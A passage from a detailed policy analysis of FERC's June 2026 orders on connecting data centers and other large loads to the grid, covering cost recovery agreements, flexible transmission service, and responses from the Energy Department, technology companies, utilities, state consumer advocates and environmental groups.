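Swett also wanted to reassure investors, and in FERC's announcement she stressed the need to "protect existing deals". Operators must allow time to finish agreements that are close to completion on the day they file new rules, rather than on 18 June, so developers had months to negotiate under the old terms. That helps anyone arranging a loan, but it may also let some large projects avoid the cost protections the same orders call for.

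Swett's description of FERC was bolder than the orders. She wrote that FERC was "no longer the sleepy, responsive agency of the past", and on Bloomberg TV she called for "interventionist and unprecedented action", according to Claims Journal's *US Regulator Makes ‘Interventionist’ Pivot to Speed Data Centers*. But at the open meeting she said that nothing in the orders intruded on state authority over power plant sites or retail sales, the Washington Examiner reported. The orders targeted grid operators, over which FERC has well-established authority. Swett left open the possibility of a national rule later, since the six regions cover only about two-thirds of the load subject to FERC-regulated rates.

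### Who pays, and which projects are real

Commissioner David Rosner gave the most confident account of the cost protections, writing in his published statement that if a data center "doesn't show up", cost recovery agreements keep residential customers from having to pay for its infrastructure. That claim is too strong because the agreements bind the data center's utility, and Rosner himself noted that only the states can divide transmission charges among a utility's retail customers. He argued more convincingly that upgrade costs can reach customers' bills while a data center is still only partly running, and that a well-designed agreement could cover that gap.

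Chang doubted that such agreements would be enough even when the data center arrives on time. She warned about contracts that promise revenue "untethered from any assessment of the actual cost" of serving a particular large load. Suppose the upgrades for a data center cost the transmission owner $30 million a year, but the agreement sets a minimum payment of $20 million because that is what ordinary transmission rates would bring in. Even if the data center opens at full size and its utility pays the $20 million as agreed, other customers still pay $10 million a year. Some of that may be fair if the new lines help them too, but FERC can't tell how much without a study of costs and benefits.

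Chang had already raised this objection when FERC considered agreements for PECO and Commonwealth Edison. She also preferred FERC's own review to "voluntary commitments that may fall short", and said the Ratepayer Protection Pledge was only part of what FERC should consider.

Rosner's other concern was speculative projects. Under current rules, a developer can ask several utilities to study the same data center and then choose the fastest or cheapest site. The extra requests waste engineers' time and can distort forecasts. Most forecasts of large loads rely heavily on information from connection requests, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presentation to consumer advocates (LBNL 2026). Planners use these forecasts to decide which lines to build and how much generating capacity to buy. If three utilities each count the same 500 MW project, the forecast rises by 1,500 MW,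 and customers may pay for capacity to serve 1,000 MW of demand that will never exist.

The orders respond with commitments that grow at each stage of the study. Rosner wanted operators to go further and screen their forecasts with objective tests, such as whether the developer controls the site. This would help, but a developer can control three sites and still intend to build on only one.

### More power through existing lines

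Every commissioner except Swett wrote in favor of alternative transmission technologies, which increase the capacity of existing lines or use them more efficiently. Commissioner Lindsay See (2026) made them central to her support for the orders. FERC's policy is to put most upgrade costs into the general rates that transmission customers pay. See supported continuing this policy with "an asterisk," saying it works for customers only if utilities pursue technologies that keep those costs down.

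The technologies address different limits. A line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags toward the ground. Its usual rating is set for unfavorable weather, so on a cool or windy day it can safely carry more. Dynamic line ratings use measurements of those conditions to raise the limit. Advanced conductors are replacement wires that carry more current, often on the same towers. Synchronous condensers are spinning machines that steady the voltage, which helps where voltage, rather than heat, is the limit.

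Electricity also divides among parallel lines according to their electrical properties, not their spare capacity, so one line can be full while its neighbor is half empty. Power flow controls shift some of the current to the emptier line. Operators can sometimes do the same by opening or closing switches, a method called topology optimization. In a separate SPP case (FERC Docket No. ER26-2592-000), Rosner called the savings from this method "real and substantial" and urged other operators to consider it.

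Chang cited several findings on rerouting power. Rerouting saved customers of two Midwestern companies, Alliant Energy and ATC, about $24 million over 12 months. In San Jose, the utility PG&E used flow controls to reduce overloads by up to 34 percent and make room for another 100 MW of firm supply at a crowded substation. An analysis of Evergy's system, which mainly serves Kansas and Missouri, found that rerouting could have removed 98 percent of the overloads associated with ten bottlenecks, but the operator had not made those changes.

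The figures are encouraging, but they all come from favorable locations, and the San Jose result is from a press release PG&E issued with the equipment maker. An extra 100 MW is a fifth of what a 500 MW data center needs. Dynamic ratings add the least capacity on hot, still afternoons, when demand is often highest. These technologies can replace some upgrades and help while others are being built, but they can't add enough capacity for a whole cluster of large data centers.

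Commissioner See accepted that the answer "may be yes or no in a given case" and wanted to respect engineers' judgment. But utilities profit from building new lines, so it matters that they must justify a conventional upgrade in writing, which gives customers and FERC an explanation to challenge.

### Running the grid with less slack

The flexible transmission services also get more from existing lines, but they do so by relying on customers to use less power at critical moments. Chang called them a "fundamental paradigm shift" from the kinds of service most of the country has used for three decades. She warned that they involve running the system "tighter" than before and relying more on batteries, load controls and backup power.

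Planners normally keep enough spare capacity on the grid to withstand the loss of a major line or power plant. In most hours, nobody uses that capacity. Non-firm service lets a data center use it if the data center agrees to stop when the capacity is needed.

Suppose two lines, each able to carry 600 MW, supply a town and a data center. On a hot afternoon the town needs 400 MW and the data center 350 MW, which the two lines together carry easily. If one line fails, the other is 150 MW over its limit. A line can usually carry an overload briefly, so the operator has perhaps several minutes to act. With ordinary firm service, planners would have strengthened the lines before the data center reached full demand. If 150 MW of its service is non-firm, the data center can open sooner, but it must cut its draw by 150 MW after a failure like this one.

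In those few minutes, the operator needs live data showing the overload and the data center's current draw, and must get its instruction to the site. Software there must then pause computing jobs, slow them down or move them elsewhere. Batteries can replace grid power almost instantly, but typically last from minutes to a few hours. Backup generators take longer to start and can then run for as long as fuel and air permits allow. The cooling system also needs power if any computers stay on. When the emergency ends, the site must increase its use of grid power gradually, because recharging its batteries adds to its normal demand.

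If the data center doesn't respond, the operator can try to change the output of nearby power plants. If that isn't enough, it can disconnect the site remotely, if the necessary equipment is installed. Otherwise it may have to black out part of the town to protect the line. If it acts too late, automatic protection shuts the line off, and the town and the data center both lose power. On a larger network, the power would shift to other lines, which might then overload too. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate and its allies had pointed out in the earlier debate that many households have no alternative supply when this happens.

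A shortage of generation is harder to manage because many flexible sites may have to respond in the same hour. If ten data centers each promise to cut 200 MW, and each succeeds 95 percent of the time independently of the others, all ten succeed only about 60 percent of the time, so planners can't safely count on the full 2,000 MW. The failures may well be linked, because a cold spell that interrupts gas supplies could stop generators at several sites at once.

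California's experience in its 2022 heat wave is somewhat reassuring. According to the consultancy E Source, a text message to 27 million residents cut demand by 2,400 MW, and the grid operator had more than 3,900 MW of batteries available. But the operator could not know how many people would respond. Demand cuts under contracts with a few closely monitored data centers should be more predictable, provided somebody tests the equipment and penalizes failures.

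Rosner argued that flexible services would reduce strain on the grid. He and Chang seem to disagree because they were making different comparisons. Rosner compared a data center that can cut its draw with one that can't, and the flexible one puts less strain on today's grid. Chang compared it with a data center that waits until new lines and power plants are ready, and the flexible one leaves less slack. Rosner's comparison matters more if the data center will connect soon in any case, and Chang's matters more if flexible service is the reason it can connect so soon.

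Rosner shared some of her concern. He noted that large loads can change their consumption within seconds, and called for better live data from them. He also urged NERC to finish the first phase of its work on reliability standards for large computing loads in 2026. FERC had found that PJM's rules do not clearly require studies of the risks observed from large loads or of how flexible loads behave, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development*.

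### What operators could expect from FERC

Commissioner David LaCerte told the operators most directly what would happen if they fell short. In his statement, attached to FERC's PJM order, he said he was prepared to play "jurisdictional hardball". He said FERC would end up "dictating the solutions" if PJM's tariff proved unlawful and its own proposals were inadequate, though he admitted that the federal government "generally does not come up with the best solutions".

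LaCerte also offered PJM an incentive to file its own proposal. Under section 205, the operator writes the first draft, which only has to be reasonable. FERC can't reject it just because another plan would be better, and it can't substitute a completely different strategy. An operator that waits for FERC to act under section 206 gives up that advantage.

The threat is credible on studies and transmission service. Gretchen Kershaw of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, a longtime FERC lawyer, told Utility Dive she thought the agency has more jurisdiction than it asserted in June. But LaCerte cited *New York v. FERC* on the agency's broad power over transmission, while See quoted the clause that limits federal power to matters the states do not regulate. If carrying out the threat meant taking over retail connections, See's vote would be doubtful, and Chang had welcomed FERC's decision not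 to claim the broader authority Wright proposed.

LaCerte was also likely to be less patient with PJM than with SPP. In March he congratulated SPP on "a really robust set of proposals". In July he called PJM's status quo "really untenable" and complained that its decision-making kept ending in gridlock, Utility Dive reported.

Lawyers at Womble Bond described the concurrences as a road map for compliance, according to Law360's *What FERC Concurrences Reveal About Large Load Priorities*. The concurrences give clear guidance on alternative technologies, which four commissioners want operators to evaluate seriously, but less clear guidance on curtailment. A filing that restricts flexible service because of general worries about reliability would probably not satisfy Rosner. One that copies PJM's new services without showing how the operator would enforce a cut would not answer Chang's questions.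 Operators would need evidence from their own grids in either case.

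## First responses from the Energy Department, technology companies and utilities

Most of the parties that had argued over federal control in 2025 praised the June orders. This was easy to do because FERC had left most of that dispute unresolved, and no operator had yet filed a rule that would cost anyone money. Several of the statements described FERC's proposals as settled rules.

### The Energy Department

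Energy Secretary Chris Wright had wanted federal control over connecting new loads above 20 MW. FERC claimed authority over transmission studies but little else. *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* (Goldberg, 2026) describes FERC as "eschewing" the national rule the Department had advocated.

Wright still welcomed the result. In a statement from the Department of Energy (2026) on the day of the vote, he said the country had to build more energy infrastructure and bring new power online faster. He didn't mention jurisdiction. His deputy James Danly, who had once chaired FERC, credited FERC Chairman Laura Swett with a "commitment to addressing Secretary Wright's directive" and called the orders "an important step" toward better connection processes, flexible arrangements and new generation. New generation is the most doubtful of these, since FERC can't order anyone to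 build a plant.

The Department had reasons to be content with less authority. Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026) that the orders shield FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its power. A national rule could have spent years in court. Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute called the orders "far more substantively ambitious" than Wright's proposal in an email to Utility Dive, quoted by Construction Dive. That is fair on transmission service, because Wright mostly asked questions about flexible loads in his draft, while FERC had already worked out three services for them in PJM.

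Rob Gramlich, an energy consultant, said FERC might assert broader jurisdiction if states are slow to write their own rules for large users (Daly and Levy, *Federal regulators order grid operators to speed power*, Associated Press, 2026).

### Technology companies

Daly and Levy reported that technology companies and data center developers welcomed the chance to connect faster. But these companies had asked for different things in 2025, and FERC's proposals matched some requests much better than others.

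| Company or group | Request in 2025 | FERC's proposal in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A federal fast track for loads above 250 MW, and priority for flexible loads | No fast track; optional services for flexible loads |
| Meta | No single national solution, a 75 MW threshold, and no faster treatment reserved for flexible loads | Six regional cases, a suggested 50 MW threshold, and one study limit for all large loads |
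| Microsoft | Credits that return what a data center pays for upgrades | Ordinary transmission rates, with a guaranteed minimum |
| Google | Long contracts with minimum payments | A guaranteed minimum, owed by the data center's utility |
| Data Center Coalition | A measured approach that respects federal and state roles | Retail sales and siting left to the states |

Meta and the Data Center Coalition got most of what they wanted. OpenAI got the least, although interim non-firm service could still let a flexible data center start before its grid upgrades are finished.

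NVIDIA sells chips for AI data centers, so it gains when they open sooner. In a statement titled *How FERC's Large-Load Interconnection Actions Help Address Grid Stress, Improve Affordability*, the company wrote that "the framework is in place". It said that large customers would fund their own network upgrades and bring new generation, and that flexible customers could get studies in as little as 60 days.

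This describes Wright's proposal better than it describes the orders. FERC's suggested study limit covers every large load, flexible or not. FERC's proposed minimum contribution may be less than the full cost of the upgrades, and FERC did not require data centers to bring any generation. Daly and Levy made a similar mistake when they reported that the orders would make data centers pay the full cost of their upgrades.

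NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in new transmission services for flexible loads. With the company Emerald AI, it is developing data centers that bring their own generation and adjust their demand to grid conditions, and it expected commercial deployment to begin later in 2026. The new services would make this design more valuable.

### Utilities and clean energy companies

The Edison Electric Institute said the orders build on regional and state processes already under way while "supporting flexibility and innovation". In 2025 it had sided with the states on retail connections and asked for a 100 MW threshold. The orders adopted its position on retail connections and gave it half of what it wanted on the threshold.

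The orders also suit utilities financially. FERC kept general transmission rates as the main way to recover upgrade costs, as utilities prefer, and the proposed cost recovery agreements would also guarantee that somebody pays. Zujian Li of Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, said the main benefit for regulated utilities was a clear framework for who pays for infrastructure and for how long, according to Construction Dive. Rating agencies mainly assess whether borrowers can repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings, so Li was looking at the orders from the perspective of utilities and their lenders.

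Municipal utilities and cooperatives that buy transmission from another company benefit less, because they would have to give the guarantee.

Power for Tomorrow, an advocacy group that favors the regulated-utility model, praised FERC for rejecting a "one-size-fits-all response". It argued that the six markets differ too much to be handled in a single case.

Companies that sell alternatives to conventional lines and plants were also pleased. The Utilize Coalition, whose backers include providers of grid flexibility, commended FERC in *Industry Leaders Commend FERC for Action on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). In *FERC Tells Grid Operators to Make it Easier to Connect Data Centers*, Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade association, praised the attention to flexible loads, newer transmission technologies and plants built beside data centers. Its managing director, Caitlin Marquis,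 also warned that unless regulators fix the process for connecting power plants, "supply won't keep up with fast-rising energy demands". Most of the other statements did not include this warning. Her members would also profit from that fix, but she was right about the gap, because FERC's proposals on new plants cover only those that serve a large load nearby.

Jeff Dennis, who directs the Electricity Customer Alliance, told Daly and Levy that the orders respond to big power users and state regulators in particular. The users faced unclear rules for connecting to high-voltage lines, and the regulators needed to know who should pay for federally approved regional projects. FERC did more for the users than for the regulators. Its proposed database of upgrade costs leaves out PJM's regional projects, and FERC did not change how regions divide the cost of such projects.

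Neil Chatterjee, a former FERC chairman, had expected FERC to propose a national rule along Wright's lines. He called the six orders "far more elegant", faster and probably easier to defend in court, in comments that Blok published in *Policy and Energy Notes with Neil*. Palmetto, a home solar company, is the publisher, and Chatterjee was open about what it might gain. He said that 10,000 homes with solar panels and batteries could substitute for a plant that runs only at peak demand. At 5 kW per battery, those homes would supply 50 MW for a few hours, a tenth of what a 500 MW data center draws. Chatterjee acknowledged that FERC had aimed the orders at large loads, not home batteries.

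### Clearer cost rules, but six sets of them

A bank considering a loan for a 300 MW data center in Ohio would want to know when the site will have full power, what the developer will owe if it opens late, and how often PJM may cut its supply. In June, the bank would have known only that the new rules had to answer these questions. FERC's proposals would eventually help with the first two, but PJM might not file its rules until November, and FERC had set itself no deadline for a decision. PJM could also leave the detailed triggers for curtailment to its manuals.

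Lawyers for developers liked the direction of the orders but were wary of the details. Jane Rueger of Perkins Coie told Utility Dive that FERC would favor projects that can prove they are "real, financeable, operationally flexible". Robert Montejo of Duane Morris, who represents data centers, said flexibility could become one of the most valuable tools for getting connected sooner. Large companies with cash, a secure site and computing work they can postpone should do well under such rules, but small developers who hope to find a tenant after securing the power may struggle.

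Mona Dajani of Cooley stressed the drawbacks of having "six regional answers to the same question", decided at different times. She warned that a preliminary deal signed under PJM's current tariff carries different risks from one signed in the Midwest or California, because each region will settle cost allocation, co-location and flexible service in its own way. The problem is real, although law firms earn fees from this kind of complexity. A National Law Review (2026) article likewise left open whether the reforms would be consistent enough to meet developers' near-term needs. The regional differences also give large companies some bargaining power, because they can move a planned campus to a region with better terms.

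Developers outside the six regions gained almost nothing from the orders. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner who now works for a firm that advises on digital infrastructure, noted that about a third of Americans live outside those regions and would not get the new cost and transparency protections. Gretchen Kershaw of Grid Strategies said these areas are the least transparent in the country.

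Standard terms won't end disputes over individual contracts. In August 2026, Microsoft told FERC that data center agreements in Wisconsin fail to protect ratepayers, and another developer accused the utility Commonwealth Edison of using monopoly power to block the developer's Illinois project (Howland, 2026, *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*).

### Do data centers lower other customers' bills?

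NVIDIA's most important claim was that new data centers can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. The available research mostly supports this for the years up to 2024, but it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen where power is already scarce.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, so fixed costs add 10 cents to the price of each kWh. A data center that draws about 115 MW around the clock buys another billion kWh a year. If it pays the same rate as everyone else and the utility needs no new equipment, the fixed cost per kWh falls to about 9.1 cents. If serving the data center costs the utility another $100 million a year, the fixed cost stays at 10 cents. The saving also disappears if the extra demand raises the price of the energy itself by a cent per kWh, because all customers pay that increase on every kWh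 they use.

NVIDIA overstated a finding from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory by a factor of ten. It wrote that each 10 percent increase in a state's electricity consumption goes with a price reduction of about 6 cents per kWh. The laboratory's paper, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), found a reduction of 0.6 cents. A 6-cent reduction would be about three quarters of the average price in North Dakota, which was 7.93 cents in 2024 according to *North Dakota has the lowest electricity prices in the country, report shows* (Gall, 2026).

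Wiser and colleagues compared price changes in the 48 contiguous states from 2019 to 2024, allowing for factors such as rooftop solar, natural gas prices and California's wildfire costs. Much of the utilities' spending in those years went to repairing or replacing old equipment, which they would have had to do anyway, so additional customers helped pay for it. The effect was smaller for households and no longer statistically significant. The researchers noted that the usual ways of dividing costs have tended to favor large customers.

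North Dakota shows the same pattern. NVIDIA wrote that the state added 23 data centers and then had the nation's largest decrease in electricity prices. The decrease was in commercial and industrial prices, while residential rates were flat or slightly lower, according to the North Dakota News Cooperative's *North Dakota's delicate electricity price balance faces challenges*. The state also already had plenty of cheap power. Coal supplied 54 percent of its generation in 2024 and wind 35 percent, as News From The States reported in *North Dakota has the cheapest electricity in the country, data shows* (2026). Low prices may have drawn data centers to the state at least as much as data centers lowered prices.

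Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to deal with this problem in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* Two of them work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities. All three looked for something that drew data centers to a state but was unrelated to its electricity prices, and chose the length of interstate highway planned there in 1947. Companies later laid fiber-optic cable along the highways, and data centers need fast connections. Using only the differences in data center growth that the highway plan predicts, they estimated that data centers lowered average residential rates by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024.

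This is better evidence than a simple correlation, and more favorable to households than the Berkeley result. But nobody can fully prove the assumption behind it, that after accounting for population and economic output, the highway plan affected electricity prices only through data centers. The link between highways and data centers is also fairly weak, although the researchers used a test designed for weak links. They warned that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect. In a shorter brief, Watten and colleagues added that it may not hold for much larger AI data centers, or for demand that never arrives.

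However, the consulting firm E3 cites a Georgia Tech working paper, which found that rates rose slightly, on average, in a group of US counties after their first data center arrived (E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, 2026). State averages can hide such local increases. E3 also notes that PJM was an exception to the pattern in the Berkeley laboratory's research.

The price trend also changed in 2025, when average residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review supported by Google's philanthropic arm. In Virginia, which NVIDIA named as a state where customers are already benefiting, prices had fallen in earlier years after adjusting for inflation, but they rose in 2025. Data centers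 were only one possible cause, along with storm repairs, fuel costs and aging equipment.

PG&E's forecast depends even more on its assumptions. Its *The Grid Is Growing, and That's Good News for Your Bill* (2026) says each additional 1,000 MW of data centers could cut rates by 1 to 2 percent "under the right conditions", which it does not define. The Columbia review describes an estimate that the utility's 10,000 MW of planned data centers could lower household bills by over 10 percent, partly because PG&E's grid runs at only 45 percent of capacity. That estimate assumes the last 1,000 MW will be about as cheap to serve as the first. Spare capacity across a whole year doesn't help much if a substation is full on summer evenings.

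California had not yet decided who would pay for transmission upgrades needed to serve data centers. PG&E wanted to recover the costs entirely through transmission rates. The Sierra Club told state regulators that PG&E's proposals risked shifting significant costs to other customers, and wanted data centers to be charged for the upgrades they trigger, in line with the benefits they receive. In *Resolution E-5455* (2026), a draft decision on a 250 MW connection for Google, the California Public Utilities Commission proposed limiting the yearly refunds of Google's advance payment to the net revenue Google brings in. If Google used less power than planned, it would get its money back more slowly, and other customers would be better protected.

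Contracts matter as much as the total cost. A utility can give a data center a confidential discount, or build a new line for it and classify the line as a general reliability project. One analysis in the Columbia review found that customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers. FERC's proposed agreements and public cost data would make some of these practices harder to carry out and easier to detect.

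They would not address the price of power itself, which may matter more. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled the effect in Texas of completing 371 announced data center projects, with a combined demand of 38,900 MW, by 2030. In the main case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh from May to October. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and transmission charges caused 32 percent. Requiring data centers to share the transmission charges saved households only 0.23 cents per kWh, while allowing new gas plants beside the data centers cut the total increase to 0.92 cents.

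The main Texas grid is outside FERC's six regions, and many of those projects will probably never open. But even in the estimate that assumed only a quarter of the announced demand, wholesale prices added 0.67 cents, more than half of the 1.12 cents they added with all of it.

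## First responses from states, consumer advocates and environmental groups

In 2025 many state officials feared that FERC would take over their role in connecting data centers. The June 2026 orders eased that fear. By mid-July, consumer advocates from five states had told FERC that it had done too little. They argued that households would still pay for power lines that data centers need, and that the states could not prevent this on their own.

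### What the states kept

State regulators responded on the day of the vote, before FERC had posted the full orders. NARUC's president, Ann Rendahl, thanked the commissioners for recognizing "the critical role of states and state regulators" (NARUC, 2026). Rendahl, who sits on Washington State's utility commission, also welcomed their attention to transparency in transmission rates, because utilities pass those costs directly to their customers. She promised fuller comments once NARUC's members had read the orders. Her statement was cautious but much friendlier than NARUC's response to the Energy Department's proposal, when the association had opposed federal control of connections outright.

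The orders eased fears of a federal takeover because developers still sign retail contracts with their local utilities under state rules. FERC wrote that it did not intend "to intrude upon state authority over retail service to large loads".

Mark Christie, the former FERC chairman who had called Wright's proposal a federal power grab, praised the agency for choosing separate orders over "the very flawed regulation" Wright had sent, Bloomberg Law reported. Jennifer Danis of the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank, pointed out that states could raise any remaining concerns in each region's case. To do so, a state commission has to intervene formally, even if it already commented on Wright's proposal.

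The question of authority may return when FERC reviews the grid operators' new rules. Matthew Christiansen, an energy lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that he saw nothing in the orders that impeded the states, but that legal questions were more likely to arise over the operators' solutions. *Accelerating grid access for large loads*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, identifies one such question: whether a data center can itself be an "eligible customer" for transmission service.

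PJM's tariff already allows this where a state requires it or a transmission owner offers it voluntarily. If a grid operator's new rules encouraged such offers, more data centers might deal directly with the transmission system, and state commissions could lose some influence over the terms.

### The filings of 17 July

Before the vote, governors and legislators of both parties had been pressing for more protection for electricity customers. Tamborrino and Kirkland (2026) named Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, among them in *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*. At the meeting where FERC approved the orders, Chairman Laura Swett said the commission was "giving the states what we've heard they want".

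Many states have a consumer advocate, a public office that represents utility customers and is separate from the commission that sets rates. On 17 July the advocates for Maryland, Ohio and Delaware, joined by the Illinois attorney general, filed objections to the PJM order, and Pennsylvania's advocate filed its own. According to Utility Dive's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026), the joint filers called it "arbitrary and capricious" for FERC to recognize a duty to address the risk of cost shifts without fixing the shifts that PJM's rules already guarantee.

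The wording and the date suggest a request for rehearing, a formal challenge that a party must make before it can take FERC to court. The Federal Power Act allows 30 days to file, and the advocates filed on the 29th. An August order from FERC (2026) on PJM's timetable also mentioned rehearing in its summary of PJM's planned reforms. But courts seldom review an order that only opens a case, so the filings were more likely to matter as an early attempt to influence what PJM would propose and FERC would accept.

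In 2025 the advocates' national association accused Wright of trying to expand FERC's jurisdiction. Asking FERC to do more in 2026 was consistent with that objection, because the advocates wanted it to change wholesale transmission charges, which only FERC can do.

They asked FERC to rule that a cost recovery agreement, which guarantees payment for network upgrades, is lawful only if it covers the full cost of the upgrades a data center needs. They also wanted PJM to promptly credit those payments to the customers who had been covering the cost. They wanted a quick ruling, arguing that every upgrade that enters rates in the meantime "embeds another cost shift".

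### One upgrade, from the transmission charge to the household bill

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, summarized a worked example from the joint filing in a press release, *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* (2026). In the example, a new data center adds 200 MW to peak demand and needs $232 million of transmission investment. The transmission owner has to collect $36 million for that investment in the first year. Under PJM's rules, other customers pay $15 million of the $36 million, or 42 percent, even though the data center opens on time and pays its bills.

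The release does not describe the surrounding zone, but a simple hypothetical one gives the same result. Suppose the zone's peak demand is 5,000 MW and its existing transmission system costs $510 million a year. Each megawatt of peak demand then costs $102,000 a year. The data center raises the total cost to $546 million and the peak to 5,200 MW, so the charge rises to $105,000 per megawatt. The data center's utility pays $21 million for the new 200 MW. The other customers pay an extra $3,000 per megawatt, or $15 million in total.

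A neighboring utility in the zone with a peak of 1,000 MW and no data centers would pay $3 million more a year. Its state commission generally has to let it recover the money because FERC has approved the charge, but the commission can decide how to divide it between households and businesses. If 250,000 households pay half, each household's bill goes up by $6 a year. Ten such data centers in the zone would raise it by about $45 a year.

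FERC's proposed agreement mainly addresses a different risk, that the data center never opens. Without guaranteed payments, the other customers would then have to cover the whole $36 million. An agreement with a minimum contribution of $21 million would reduce their share to $15 million, the same amount they would pay if the data center opened. Only a minimum of $36 million, credited to the other customers, would remove the cost shift. FERC left the amount open, so the advocates had good reason to ask about it.

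A state commission can charge a data center more than an average share of its utility's transmission bill, so that the utility's other customers pay less. But it can't make that data center pay the neighboring utility's $3 million, particularly if the neighbor is in another state. The five advocates noted that some PJM zones cross state borders, and said that transmission owners and customers were challenging even the limited steps states had taken. "State regulators cannot change PJM's federally approved rules," said David Lapp, who heads the Maryland office.

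The 42 percent figure depends on inputs the advocates chose, so it is not a forecast. The first year is also usually the most expensive, because a line's annual cost falls as it depreciates, while the data center keeps paying toward the rest of the zone's system. Other customers may also get some use from the line. But the example leaves out the large regional projects whose costs PJM spreads much more widely.

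The advocates are right that upgrades for new demand can raise everyone else's charge, but such upgrades can also lower it. In this example, the upgrade costs $180,000 a year per megawatt of new demand, compared with $102,000 for the existing system, so everyone else's charge rises. If the upgrade had cost $50,000 a year per megawatt, the charge would have fallen.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, had described another weakness months before the June orders, when FERC had just approved agreements between Commonwealth Edison in Illinois and five data centers. In *FERC Undermines Trump’s Useless Big Tech Ratepayer Pledge*, the group's energy program director, Tyson Slocum, objected that the data centers' payments were based on current estimates of the utility's costs. If those costs grew during the contract, households could have to pay the difference. Slocum wanted FERC to hold hearings on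 each agreement before approving it.

The same problem could affect the agreements FERC proposed in June. A minimum payment tied to the upgrade's actual annual cost would protect households better than a fixed sum, but it would leave the developer less certain about its costs.

### What a state tariff can add

Because FERC's proposed agreement binds the utility, the state has to make sure that the utility can collect the money from the data center.

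AEP Ohio's tariff, which has an exit fee and a minimum payment of 85 percent of contracted demand, is an example of how this can work. If the data center in the advocates' example signed for 200 MW on those terms but used only 100 MW, it would still pay for 170 MW. At $105,000 per megawatt, it would pay $17.85 million for transmission, leaving the utility $3.15 million short of the $21 million it had guaranteed. Without the minimum, the data center would pay $10.5 million and the utility would be $10.5 million short.

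An 85 percent minimum therefore closes most of the gap, but a commission could close all of it by requiring the retail contract to match the utility's own guarantee in amount, duration and security. Security matters because a bankrupt developer can't pay an exit fee. Virginia requires collateral, but even its 14-year minimum contract term covers only part of the several decades over which customers usually pay for a transmission line.

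In August, Lapp's office urged Maryland's utility commission to act before PJM committed the state's households to power plant costs based on forecasts of data center growth. PJM could soon lock in hundreds of millions of dollars of such costs over 15 years, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Immediate action needed to protect customers from data center-driven costs*. The office wanted the commission to examine utilities' demand forecasts before they reached PJM, since "after-the-fact actions cannot protect customers" if the data centers never arrive. A tariff for large loads does little to reduce this risk, because it binds only developers who sign contracts.

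### Maryland's bill for lines to Virginia

Maryland was already disputing much larger costs. Its consumer advocate had a separate complaint before FERC about regional transmission projects. PJM had charged part of their cost to Maryland, although the new demand came mainly from data centers in Virginia. On 16 June, two days before FERC's vote, 80 Maryland lawmakers asked FERC for relief from $2 billion of these costs. They wrote that Maryland customers would otherwise pay $1.6 billion over the next ten years, according to Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*.

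Lapp said the June order had the same intent as his complaint but covered only future costs. The complaint also seeks relief from costs PJM has already assigned for projects approved over the past three years. Most of those costs had not yet reached customers' bills, so FERC could still prevent much of the harm without ordering refunds. Lapp wanted PJM to charge the data centers and the zones where they are.

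Lorig Charkoudian, a Democratic state delegate who signed the letter, accepted that Maryland benefits from new transmission but said the state was "paying more than our fair share". That claim is hard to settle because someone has to estimate how much each zone benefits from a line that also makes the wider grid more reliable.

Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that FERC's demand for better data could lead it to change who pays for transmission. Once FERC knows how much of the rise in transmission costs comes from data centers, it could assign more of the costs to the zones where demand is growing and let the states there decide how much to charge data centers. Silverman cautioned that FERC had not decided whether to do this.

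Pennsylvania's advocate had asked FERC to deal with both regional projects and the local ones that transmission owners plan themselves. Reforming only the charges for local projects would shrink a cost shift like the one in the advocates' example, but Maryland would still pay for lines to Virginia. Small utilities that share a zone with data centers would gain little if FERC reformed only the regional charges.

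### Environmental groups

The Sierra Club (2026) gave the most favorable response of any environmental group, also before FERC had published the full orders. The club had collected more than 4,000 comments from its members on the Energy Department's proposal. The members asked that data center owners pay the cost of powering their sites, that FERC encourage cheap clean energy, that the rush to supply data centers not undermine state climate policies, and that the electric system serve all consumers, especially small residential ones. Jessi Eidbo, a senior adviser, said FERC "took notice" of the members' concerns about bills, health and the environment, but warned that the details would need "significant fine-tuning".

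The club credited FERC with protecting consumers from "any costs incurred by large loads". That is a fair reading of FERC's announcement, but the orders promise less protection from transmission costs and do not address the cost of power itself. The club got more of what it wanted on state climate policies, because FERC stayed out of decisions about power plants. The orders also create opportunities for clean energy through batteries and new plants near data centers, but developers can use the same rules to build gas plants.

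In *FERC Data Center Order Prioritizes Demand, Leaves Clean Energy Behind* (2026), Dani Hupper, federal affairs director at the climate policy group Evergreen Action, called the protection against transmission costs "a step in the right direction" but said policymakers should also require data centers to run on clean power. FERC can't impose such a requirement, but a state can include one in a retail contract, much as Michigan required an Oracle subsidiary to pay for energy storage.

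Hupper also called clean energy the cheapest way for data centers to meet their growing demand without raising other people's costs. Whether it is the cheapest depends on the site. Wind and solar farms have no fuel costs, but a data center that runs around the clock also needs storage or another power source for calm nights.

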